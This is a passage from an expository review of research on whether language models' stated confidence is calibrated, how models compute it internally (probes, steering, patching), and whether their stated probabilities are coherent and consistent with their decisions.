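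Other recent tests are less favourable. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence on a short scale while working on proofs, and found none well calibrated overall. At the highest rating, however, the calibration error was only 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to identify a teenager's writing. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed reliably between the models, so stated confidence was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right. This was a single, unusual task, but it shows that a model's good record on school science need not carry over to other kinds of judgement.

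### Before and after post-training

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the probabilities the model assigned to the options in multiple-choice questions were almost perfectly calibrated before post-training and clearly less so afterwards. Many researchers have since blamed post-training for the overconfidence of language models. Michael and colleagues suggest that this could happen if people prefer confident answers, because a model trained on their preferences will learn to report more confidence.

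Research on later models partly supports this. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to describe their own behaviour accurately, cites studies in which calibration got worse after reinforcement learning, which trains a model to maximise a reward. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites Xie and colleagues (2026), whose explanation is that training a model to imitate good examples tends to keep its confidence calibrated, while reinforcement learning makes it overconfident.

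But the GPT-4 result was about token probabilities, which can differ from the confidence a model states. Reasoning models go through a lot of reward-based training, and their stated confidence was better calibrated than chat models' on LifeEval. Claude Opus 4.6 also went through post-training, and its stated confidence was fairly well calibrated on ConfidenceBench. The effect of post-training on calibration seems to depend on what is rewarded. Rewarding only correct answers does not encourage a model to report uncertainty, but developers can also reward calibrated reports.

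### Forecasts of real events

A model cannot have memorised the answers to questions about the future. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) asked five models 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on events, using only questions settled after the models' training data ended. The models gave a probability with each answer. Claude Opus 4.5 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.120 and GPT-5.2 had 0.395. Nel took this as evidence that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

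The figure for GPT-5.2 probably results from a misinterpretation of the numbers it reported. The prompt asked for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes", so a model that expects "no" should report less than 50%. The published scores imply that GPT-5.2 answered "no" about 230 times, but it reported a number below 50% only once. It presumably reported its confidence in whichever answer it gave. If so, the ECE calculation treated a correct "no" given with 96% confidence as 96% confidence in "yes".

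GPT-5.2's reports averaged 80% when read as confidence in its own answers, and 65% of those answers were right. The model was still overconfident, but much less than its ECE of 0.395 suggests. The other models except Claude Opus 4.5 show the same mismatch between answers and probabilities, so their ECEs are unreliable too. Claude's reports covered the whole scale. Its Brier score was 0.227, slightly better than the 0.24 it would have got by always reporting 40%, the share of questions that resolved "yes".

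Systems built for forecasting, which usually search for news and combine several forecasts, do much better. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with the superforecasters.

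The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison has to adjust for differences between the old and new questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but it also points out that when GPT-4.5 saw prediction-market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. This matters because a model that copies a well-calibrated price will produce well-calibrated forecasts without having judged the uncertainty itself. Copying can't explain all of the AI systems' performance, because they also matched the superforecasters on questions drawn from statistical data series, which have no market price.

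The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having ten professional forecasters compete each season. They can see and discuss one another's predictions, which are hidden from the AI systems. The score for a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(AI team's probability / professionals' probability),

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. In the second quarter of 2025, the ten best AI systems averaged −20.03 as a team. That is like giving 57% to an outcome to which the professionals gave 70%. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, reported −1.25 for the spring of 2026. In the summer it was −0.26, according to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a difference well within chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

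Like the Brier score, these scores reflect both calibration and discrimination, so two teams can tie even if one is better calibrated. But a badly overconfident team would be unlikely to match the professionals' logarithmic score.

The AI team's forecast also combined predictions from ten systems, so it is weak evidence about the probability a single model gives when a user asks for one. Metaculus also runs simpler systems, each of which gives one model a news summary and a fixed prompt, then combines five of the model's forecasts. In spring 2026 the best of these, based on GPT-5.1, came 18th out of 173. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimated in November that general-purpose models were about six months behind the specialised systems.

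## What happens inside a model when it states its confidence?

Suppose we ask a model who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and it answers "Charles Darwin". We then ask how confident it is, and it replies "highly likely". The model may have estimated its chance of being right while answering, then retrieved that estimate when we asked about its confidence. Or it may have made the estimate only when we asked, using the text so far. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, call these possibilities cached retrieval and just-in-time computation. The reply doesn't show which happened, so they looked for evidence in the model's activations.

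### Reading and changing activations

A model's activations at one token in one layer form a list of thousands of numbers, h. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fitted weight and adds up the results to get its reading, w · h, where w is the list of weights. Moving h in the direction of w raises the reading, while moving it at right angles to w leaves the reading unchanged.

A probe can find information in the activations h that the model never uses. To learn what the activations do, researchers change them and see whether the output changes. In steering, they replace h with h + αv, where v is some direction and the sign of α determines which way the model is pushed. In patching, they overwrite h with activations recorded in a different run.

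### Confidence stored after the answer

Kumaran and colleagues worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. Their prompt contained a trivia question and the model's earlier answer, followed by a line break. It then gave instructions to choose one of ten categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and ended with "Confidence:". Gemma had answered 77% of the questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71.

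Activations at a token depend only on that token and the text before it, so at the line break Gemma has processed the answer but not the request for a confidence rating. If its activations there already determine the rating, Gemma must have computed the rating before it processed the request.

To find a steering direction, the researchers averaged the activations for 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 that it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the direction could not just reflect the difference between right and wrong answers. Adding the direction at the line break raised the confidence that Gemma later stated, and subtracting it lowered that confidence. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also worked, but in layers 30 to 35, as we would expect if the information moved from the line break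 to the colon. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

Steering shows that the line break can influence the rating, but not that it normally does. In the patching experiment, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, which removed the information about what Gemma had answered. Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original activations only at the line break, in a single layer, recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. Restoring the next token recovered none. The researchers acknowledge that other mechanisms may contribute.

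The line break might instead hold a description of the answer, which the model evaluates later. To test this, the researchers copied line-break activations from one question to another. Suppose Gemma is sure about Darwin but unsure who wrote some obscure novel. If the line break held only a description of the answer, copying its activations from the novel question into the Darwin question should cause general confusion. But the ratings moved towards the confidence of the question that supplied the activations. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence did not have this effect.

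They also blocked attention, the mechanism by which the computation at one token uses information from earlier tokens. Preventing the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. This is evidence against just-in-time computation. In a shorter prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed about 21% of ratings. Blocking the same path in the full prompt made no difference, probably because the information could also travel through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between.

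Even if Gemma stores an estimate, it can't convert that estimate into "Likely" or "Very good chance" until it has processed the list of categories. This later step could introduce further errors.

### First-order and second-order confidence

Neuroscientists who study decisions disagree about a similar question in people. On a first-order account, the evidence behind a choice also determines confidence in it. Someone who judges that a cloud of dots is drifting left will be confident if the evidence for "left" was strong. On a second-order account, confidence comes from a further evaluation of the choice, and this evaluation can use other information. This account more easily explains how people can press the wrong button and immediately realise their mistake.

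Kumaran and colleagues interpret the first-order account of a language model as the claim that its stated confidence simply reports token probabilities. They tried to predict Gemma's confidence ratings from six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including the average and the lowest. Together these explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, and adding the line-break activations explained a further 38%. Steering at the last token before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token, had no effect on the ratings. The researchers conclude that Gemma evaluates how well the answer fits the question, as a second-order account would suggest.

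The six summaries describe only the answer that Gemma gave. They leave out how the remaining probability was divided, for example between "Charles Darwin", "Darwin" and "Alfred Russel Wallace", so some of the extra 38% could still come from the probabilities of other answers. The extra information also didn't make the stated confidence more accurate than the average token probability, which had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence.

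Evidence from error detection also favours the second-order account. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues had models check their answers and then try to correct them (*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, 2026). Stated confidence was a far better predictor than token probabilities of which errors the models would detect. The activations just after the answer improved the prediction further and also predicted which errors a model could correct.

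However, the second evaluation may be closer to a readiness to stand by the answer than to a probability that the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. In four models answering without written reasoning, the remainder predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49), but it still predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations just after the answer predicted that later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66.

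### Accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared the internal signals for accuracy and stated confidence in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used one prompt to have the model solve a problem, with no mention of confidence, and another to have it rate its chance of solving the problem from 0 to 100, without solving it. They fitted one probe to predict how often the model got a problem right in 50 attempts, and another to predict its rating. In Qwen, the accuracy probe's predictions had a 0.80 correlation with the actual success rate.

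We can compare the two probes' directions by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ · w₂) / (|w₁| |w₂|)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen, it was below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains the information it needs for a good report but does not use it.

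Directions at right angles can still give related readings. If two of the numbers in h always rise and fall together, a probe that uses only the first and a probe that uses only the second have a cosine of zero, but their readings agree perfectly. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared sets of several directions for each signal. The strongest correlation they found between the two sets was 0.40, and in most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. When they defined the directions by differences between average activations, as in steering, the cosine reached 0.26. So the two signals are related in this model, but only weakly.

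In a third prompt, Miao and Ungar asked for both a rating and a solution, and the cosine fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging it. But they asked for the rating first and took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The change must come from the instruction to do both tasks, or from the model preparing to do them.

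### Steering the report towards the probe

Miao and Ungar used both signals to correct the models' ratings. To find a direction for stated confidence, they added notes to the rating prompt, some of which told the model to be very cautious. They took the average difference between activations that led to high and low ratings of the same problem. Adding this direction raised Mistral's average rating on maths problems from 65% to 99%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23%. Since the notes produced many of the low ratings, the direction may partly represent an instruction to be cautious. A direction found on maths problems also shifted ratings of general-knowledge questions, so it was not specific to maths.

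Their method has two stages:

1. The accuracy probe predicts how often the model will solve the problem. The researchers first adjust its predictions using problems with known results.
2. They look up the steering strength α that produces that level of confidence on average, and ask for a rating while steering at that strength.

For example, if the probe predicts 40%, they choose the α at which the model's ratings average 40%. The table shows the calibration error on maths problems.

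| Model | ECE without steering | ECE with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

These errors measure the gap between the average of 50 ratings and the share of 50 attempts that succeeded, so they aren't comparable with errors for single answers. The improvement is large, but the calibration comes from the probe, and anyone who can run the probe could show users its prediction without steering the model. The experiment shows that the activations contain a usable estimate of accuracy and that researchers can make the model's stated confidence match it, but not that a steered model uses that estimate on its own.

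### Parts of the model that raise confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that make it confident in wrong answers. They studied post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. For each question a model had got wrong, they replaced its answer in the conversation with the right one and asked for its confidence again. They selected the cases where confidence fell sharply and traced the fall to particular parts of the network.

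Removing 3,000 of a model's connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of its preference for high confidence numbers over low ones. The parts most important to this preference were mainly in the middle and late layers, and each model used largely the same ones for different sets of questions. In Qwen, only three of the top ten were shared with the parts that retrieve the answer.

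In a control experiment on Qwen, even replacing a wrong answer with the right one lowered the model's confidence. For example, when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model answered "architect", and the researchers replaced this with "politician" (the right answer), "political leader", "priest" or "board game". Across many questions, all four kinds of replacement lowered the preference for high numbers by similar amounts (8.5, 8.2, 7.7 and 8.7 on the researchers' scale). These parts of the network therefore seem to raise confidence in whatever the model itself answered, whether or not it is true.

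This result applies to cases the researchers selected because confidence fell. In other cases, the right answer raised confidence, and the ten most important parts of the network were entirely different. So even these small models can respond to the truth of an answer, but through different parts of the network.

Steering the parts that raise confidence reduced Llama's ECE on one set of trivia questions from 0.570 to 0.020. Milder steering gave a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161), so the stronger steering probably made the ratings worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues offer steering as evidence about the mechanism, not as the best way to calibrate a model. In all four of their comparisons, the best ordinary recalibration of the stated numbers achieved a lower ECE than steering did.

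### Can all of these findings be true?

A report can depend on an internal estimate and still distort it. Suppose a model stores well-calibrated estimates of 0.9 for one answer and 0.5 for another, but reports them as 95% and 90%. Steering, patching and swapping would all change the reports, as they did in Gemma, but the second report would still be far too high.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* describes a model with roughly this fault. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast events, a probe and the model's stated confidence separated right forecasts from wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. But the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time. Part of the probe's advantage in calibration is expected, because it learned its numerical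 scale from known outcomes. In another model, GLM-4.5-Air, the AUROC was 0.783 for the probe and 0.691 for stated confidence, so that model's stated confidence also lost information about which answers were right.

The studies also measured confidence at different times. Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma about an answer it had already given, while Miao and Ungar asked models to rate their chances without answering. A model can't retrieve an evaluation of an answer it hasn't produced, so a weak link between accuracy and confidence in Miao and Ungar's study is compatible with Gemma having stored an evaluation of its answer.

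Researchers still disagree about how far the stored state concerns correctness. Kumaran and colleagues describe it as an evaluation of answer quality, but Zhao and colleagues found parts of the network that raise confidence in true and false answers alike. Both groups, like Miao and Ungar, included a version of Qwen2.5-7B, but they ran different tests on it. Gemma's AUROC of 0.71 fits both descriptions, because a confidence report that combines some evidence of correctness with a general preference for the model's own answers could easily score that well.

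### Longer reasoning

Most of this evidence comes from short answers with no written reasoning, and the researchers altered activations only in open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, which are far less capable than the leading models of late 2026. Kumaran and colleagues repeated their experiments on a reasoning model, Magistral Small. Patching and swapping at the line break still changed its confidence, but erasing the information there did not, apparently because the model could also retrieve it from the written reasoning.

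Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. On average, the models proposed an answer about eight times per response, although 87% of responses contained only one distinct answer. The researchers asked for a confidence rating after each proposal and used the ratings to find a latent confidence direction along which they could steer the models. Steering towards high confidence made the models less likely to continue with a word such as "Wait" and shortened the rest of the response by about 1,300 tokens. Steering towards low confidence lengthened it by about 2,500 tokens. Neither changed accuracy much.

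In the reverse test, steering along a direction that separated final proposals from earlier ones changed how often the models reconsidered, but had much less effect on their stated confidence. Without steering, stated confidence was only weakly related to whether a model stopped at a given proposal. The rank correlation was 0.15, and the highest value possible with these data was 0.59.

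## Are models' stated probabilities consistent with one another and with what the models do?

We can test a model's stated probabilities by prompting it, without access to its activations. We can ask for the probabilities of related claims and check whether they are consistent, or give the model a decision that depends on a probability and check whether its choice agrees with the number it stated. Suppose a model gives rain a 70% chance. If it also gives a dry day a 40% chance, or bets on dry weather at even odds, we have reason to doubt that the 70% describes anything stable.

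### Betting against a model's forecasts

By de Finetti's theorem, a set of probabilities is incoherent exactly when someone betting at those prices can be sure of a profit. Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the size of that profit. Write pᵢ for the probability the model gives to event i, and bᵢ for the bettor's stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The measure is

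L(p) = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The sum is the bettor's profit in outcome j, the minimum is the profit in the bettor's worst outcome, and the maximum is the highest worst-case profit that any allowed set of bets can achieve. Without the limit on total stakes, a bettor could double the profit by doubling every bet.

In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a stock's falling by up to one standard deviation the next day, and 0.3833 to its rising by less than one. It gave 0.8167 to a move within one standard deviation, although the two parts add up to only 0.7833. At these odds, a bettor can buy a bet on each part that pays a third of a unit, for 0.2611 in total, and sell a bet on the whole range with the same payout for 0.2722. If the stock stays within the range, the bettor collects a third of a unit on one part and pays out a third on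 the whole. If it doesn't, no bet pays. The bettor keeps 0.011 either way. The distance from coherence is also 0.011, because raising the probability of each part and lowering that of the whole by this amount would make the three consistent, and no smaller set of changes would.

Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 forecasts from 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each prompt in the main test gave the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked about the next day's return. The researchers divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 questions. The model answered each question in a separate session, as if different users had asked.

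The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, roughly a hundredfold difference. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, because next-day returns are hard to predict and accuracy had little room to vary. The models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91, so the more coherent models were usually also more accurate.

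Even GPT-OSS-120B's small incoherence is too large to come from rounding, since the models gave probabilities to four decimal places. Random variation wasn't the main cause either, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions. Its incoherence also grew when the questions had more logical connections, such as those linking the returns of two stocks.

### Separate conversations and irrelevant details

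Andrews and Sarkar then added short notes to the prompt that should have made no difference. In these, the user mentioned having had coffee, or a phone battery at 70%, or feeling optimistic about the stock. Most of the notes increased incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. One of the largest effects came from a note in which the user admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Such a remark might increase incoherence by raising the stated probabilities of both outcomes. If the probability of a rise goes from 0.50 to 0.55 in one session, and the probability of no rise does the same in another, the two sum to 1.10.

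These follow-up tests covered only GPT-OSS-120B, chosen partly because it seemed unusually coherent. A tenfold increase would bring its figure to about 0.02, still far below Mistral's 0.199.

When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions in one prompt, its incoherence fell almost to zero. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) likewise found that stronger models are mostly coherent within one conversation but often incoherent across different ones. A model can make its answers consistent when the others are in its context, but most users ask one question at a time, so they won't get this benefit.

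Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, argues that learning to predict text can itself cause incoherence across conversations. Suppose half of all writers assert a claim and half deny it, and that 80% of those who assert it write formally, compared with 20% of those who deny it. A perfect predictor of text will give the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after a casual one. Someone could then buy a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true for 20p and sell it for 80p. Both probabilities are correct predictions of what people write, because style is evidence of who is writing, but the style of a user's question is not evidence about the answer. More data of the same kind would not remove the difference.

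### Updating on evidence

Probabilities should also fit together over time. Suppose a model gives a patient a 10% chance of having a disease, and says that a test is positive for 80% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it. By Bayes' theorem, its probability after a positive test should be

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31.

If it says 60% instead, its numbers conflict.

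Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found that language models do not reliably update by Bayes' theorem. *From Prompts to Posteriors* reports that models answering without written reasoning were inconsistent with their own earlier numbers and inaccurate on simple problems with a known solution. Capability seems to help, since *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pretrained models updated more consistently with the theorem.

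Models' probabilities can change even without new evidence. In *From Drift to Coherence*, models answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, and their probabilities drifted over the first few answers. A coherent reasoner's probabilities would not drift, because its own earlier answers are not new evidence.

### Predicting decisions from one number

Small incoherences may not matter much if a model's reports and decisions still follow a common belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one number per case could account for a model's answers to many different questions. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

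- patients who might have chronic kidney disease;
- players who might be the werewolf in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles;
- social science experiments in which the average result might be higher in one condition than in the other.

Nine models answered 16 questions about each case, each in a separate prompt. For three questions, the model stated how likely the event was, as a number, a range or a phrase. For the other 13, it made a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One decision question gave no rule, and the rest came in matched sets of three. In one set, for example, the first prompt gave the rule to screen if the chance of disease was at least 10%. The second offered a bet that won 9 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. The third described missing a case as nine times as bad as an unnecessary screening. If p is the probability of disease, the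 bet is worth taking when 9p ≥ 1 − p, or p ≥ 0.1, so all three prompts should lead to the same decision.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case had a hidden degree of belief z between 0 and 1. The stated probability varies randomly around z, and the chance of a "yes" to decision question j rises with z:

ln[Pr(yes) / Pr(no)] = αⱼ + βⱼ ln[z / (1 − z)], with βⱼ > 0.

They estimated αⱼ and βⱼ from one set of cases. For each new case, they inferred z from the three probability reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, inferring z from the decisions to predict the reports.

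The predictions were accurate for the most capable models. Given two cases that a model answered differently, they put the cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, and they explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Allowing two hidden numbers per case didn't improve the predictions. For the strongest models, the predictions also remained accurate for types of decision and domains that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the equations. Weaker models were much less predictable.

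A user normally sees one stated probability, not 16 answers. In the best models, that probability alone recovered over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Smolin and Wilder measured predictive power by how far predictions exceeded chance (0.5). For example, if the other answers together put cases in the right order 90% of the time and the stated probability did so 87% of the time, the stated probability would recover 0.37/0.40, or about 92%.

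Every prompt included an instruction to reason before answering. A model instructed to screen anyone with at least a 10% chance of disease may therefore estimate that chance in its reasoning and compare it with 10%. The results show that a model's separate estimates agree, but they don't show that it retrieves the same stored estimate each time.

### Framing and reasoning

Smolin and Wilder also calculated the value of z at which each model became more likely to say yes than no. For the strongest model they illustrate, GPT-5.6 Terra, this value was close to the threshold in the instructions. Weaker models such as Gemma 3 4B were further off, and their thresholds varied with how the prompt described the decision. The threshold was often higher for accepting a bet than for an equivalent decision described another way. This could reflect something like risk aversion. It could also mean that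 a model ranks cases consistently but has no fixed numerical scale, so that a reported "60%" and a betting threshold of 60% are not the same point.

The hidden belief also depends partly on the conversation. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, without committing to a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece. Differences in the preceding reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case. In a further test, a model's answers usually predicted its other answers better when both followed the same reasoning, though answers that followed different reasoning were still informative. A probability that a model states in one conversation is therefore a weaker guide to what it will do in another conversation than in the same one.

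### Mismatches between reports and decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, used a stricter test. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, they asked for a decision to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability reflects everything the model has inferred about the patient, the decision should add no information about whether the patient has the condition. Suppose a model gives a probability of 30% for each patient in a large group. If the patients it diagnoses have the condition more often than the others, its decisions contain information that the 30% left out.

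All 16 combinations of model and medical dataset failed this test, though by different amounts. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but by only 5% or 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high or minimal reasoning. Recalibrating the probabilities did not remove the problem. Only one combination clearly failed a second test of whether decisions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises.

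*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' actions can contradict their stated confidence. One test was whether models bet in the direction their beliefs implied. If a model gives an event a 70% probability, and a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens is priced at 60p, the model should buy the ticket rather than sell it. Another test was whether models kept their answers when a user challenged them. Some kept answers they had little confidence in and gave up others they were more confident about.

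Yamin, Tang and colleagues disagree with Smolin and Wilder partly because they use a different criterion. They treat the stated probability as the belief itself, whereas Smolin and Wilder treat it as a noisy measurement of the belief. Suppose a model's underlying estimate is 0.4 for one patient and 0.2 for another, but it reports 0.3 for both, perhaps because it tends to report certain numbers. If it then diagnoses only the first patient, the decision adds information that the stated probability lacks, and the model fails the stricter test even though both decisions fit its underlying estimates. When Smolin and Wilder applied a version of the stricter test to the beliefs they had inferred, the violations were small for highly capable models. That version was easier to pass because they had inferred the beliefs partly from the decisions.

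A model's stated probabilities can predict its behaviour well and still be incoherent in the way that Andrews and Sarkar measured. An error of two percentage points gives a bettor a sure profit but hardly changes how a model ranks patients. Yamin, Tang and colleagues checked coherence separately, by testing whether a model's probability of disease equalled the average of its probabilities for different kinds of patient, weighted by the model's estimate of how common each kind was. The models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

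Risk aversion could explain a refusal to bet, but not a bet in the wrong direction, so criteria alone don't account for what Pal and colleagues found. The models and the tasks matter too. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had stated in the same response. When they reasoned first, the rate was 5% to 8% for three of the six. A challenge from a user also differs from a medical decision, because it may change the model's confidence as well as test it. Across the studies, the match between stated probabilities and behavior is imperfect, and capable models that reason first come closest.

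### Declining to answer

Whether a model answers a question at all should depend on its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence on 1,000 four-option questions, then asked the questions again with a fifth option, to decline. They warned in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

GPT-4o declined to answer 57% of the questions. The confidence it had shown when required to answer predicted which ones it declined. This confidence was measured by token probabilities, recalibrated on other questions. A rise of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 percentage points, and the model was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 0.77. The effect of confidence was about ten times that of the question's general difficulty or of its wording and topic.

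However, GPT-4o did not use its confidence efficiently when choosing which questions to answer. Its accuracy was 63.7% when it had to answer every question and only 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. The same token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90, so declining the questions on which its confidence was lowest would have raised accuracy much more.

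To test whether confidence causes a model to answer, Kumaran and colleagues steered the activations of Gemma 3 27B. The model declined 66.5% of questions when steered towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence. This shows that the steering direction controls the decision to answer, but it is weaker evidence that the direction represents confidence in the answer. The direction came from comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred its best answer to the "decline" option with questions on which the preference was weak. Steering along it could therefore make declining more or less attractive without changing the model's confidence in its answer.

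In a final experiment, the researchers told models to decline whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. Both the threshold and the model's confidence had large effects on how often it declined. But the prompt that worked for GPT-4o failed with Gemma, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that made Gemma decline most often at a threshold of 100%. A model may therefore be able to follow such a rule, but only with certain wordings.

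Models may also fail to become more cautious when wrong answers are penalized more heavily. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and declining scores 0, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 90%. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models often stated their uncertainty accurately but acted as if errors carried almost no penalty, even when the penalty was severe. A model's confidence can affect whether it answers even if its threshold for answering doesn't suit the penalty.

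### Training for coherence

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes a training penalty equal to the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model, which developers could calculate from the model's answers alone. In theory, making probabilities coherent need not reduce accuracy. If a forecaster gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, the average squared error is (0.16 + 0.36)/2 = 0.26 whatever the weather, and moving both numbers to 0.5 reduces it to 0.25. Andrews intends the penalty to supplement other training signals.

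Dragonevskiy tried such a penalty on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. The penalty applied when the model's probabilities for a claim and its negation didn't sum to 1, or when it gave the same claim different probabilities in Russian and English prompts. The table shows the guaranteed profit from bets on a claim and its negation, and accuracy on two kinds of question that were not in the training data.

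| Training | Profit per unit staked | Accuracy on facts | Accuracy on chains of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 55% | 73% |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 83% | 94% |
| Facts and betting penalty | 0.003 | 79% | 70% |
| Facts, weaker betting penalty and Brier score | 0.0015 | 85% | 91% |

The betting penalty alone nearly eliminated this kind of incoherence, but two of the four training runs went wrong. Models can satisfy the penalty by giving everything a probability of 0.5, or by giving extreme probabilities that agree with one another but have little to do with the truth. Adding a Brier score, which rewards accuracy, prevented this in most of the ten later runs. The same settings were less stable with a 7-billion-parameter model, and one of four runs collapsed. Some of the improvement on negations came from the Brier score, which reduced the profit to 0.118 without the betting penalty.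 The Brier score did not reduce the differences between prompts in the two languages, and the improvement there came from the betting penalty.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues trained their six small models to make decisions that fit the probabilities the models stated. In one example, the model decides whether to offer support to a student who may drop out. The loss is 100 for supporting a student who would have stayed anyway, and 1,000 for failing to support one who drops out. If p is the probability of dropping out, offering support has an expected loss of 100(1 − p) and withholding it has an expected loss of 1,000p, so the model should offer support when p is at least 100/1,100, or about 9%. The researchers first asked each model for p without mentioning any losses. They then trained it to repeat that probability once it knew the losses, and to choose the action with the lower expected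 loss.

Before training, mentioning the costs changed the models' probabilities much more than random variation would, even though the evidence about the student was the same. Training greatly reduced these shifts and made the models' decisions more consistent with their stated probabilities, including in subject areas not covered in training. Three models that learned to write out the calculation chose the wrong action less than 2% of the time when the decision took a familiar form.

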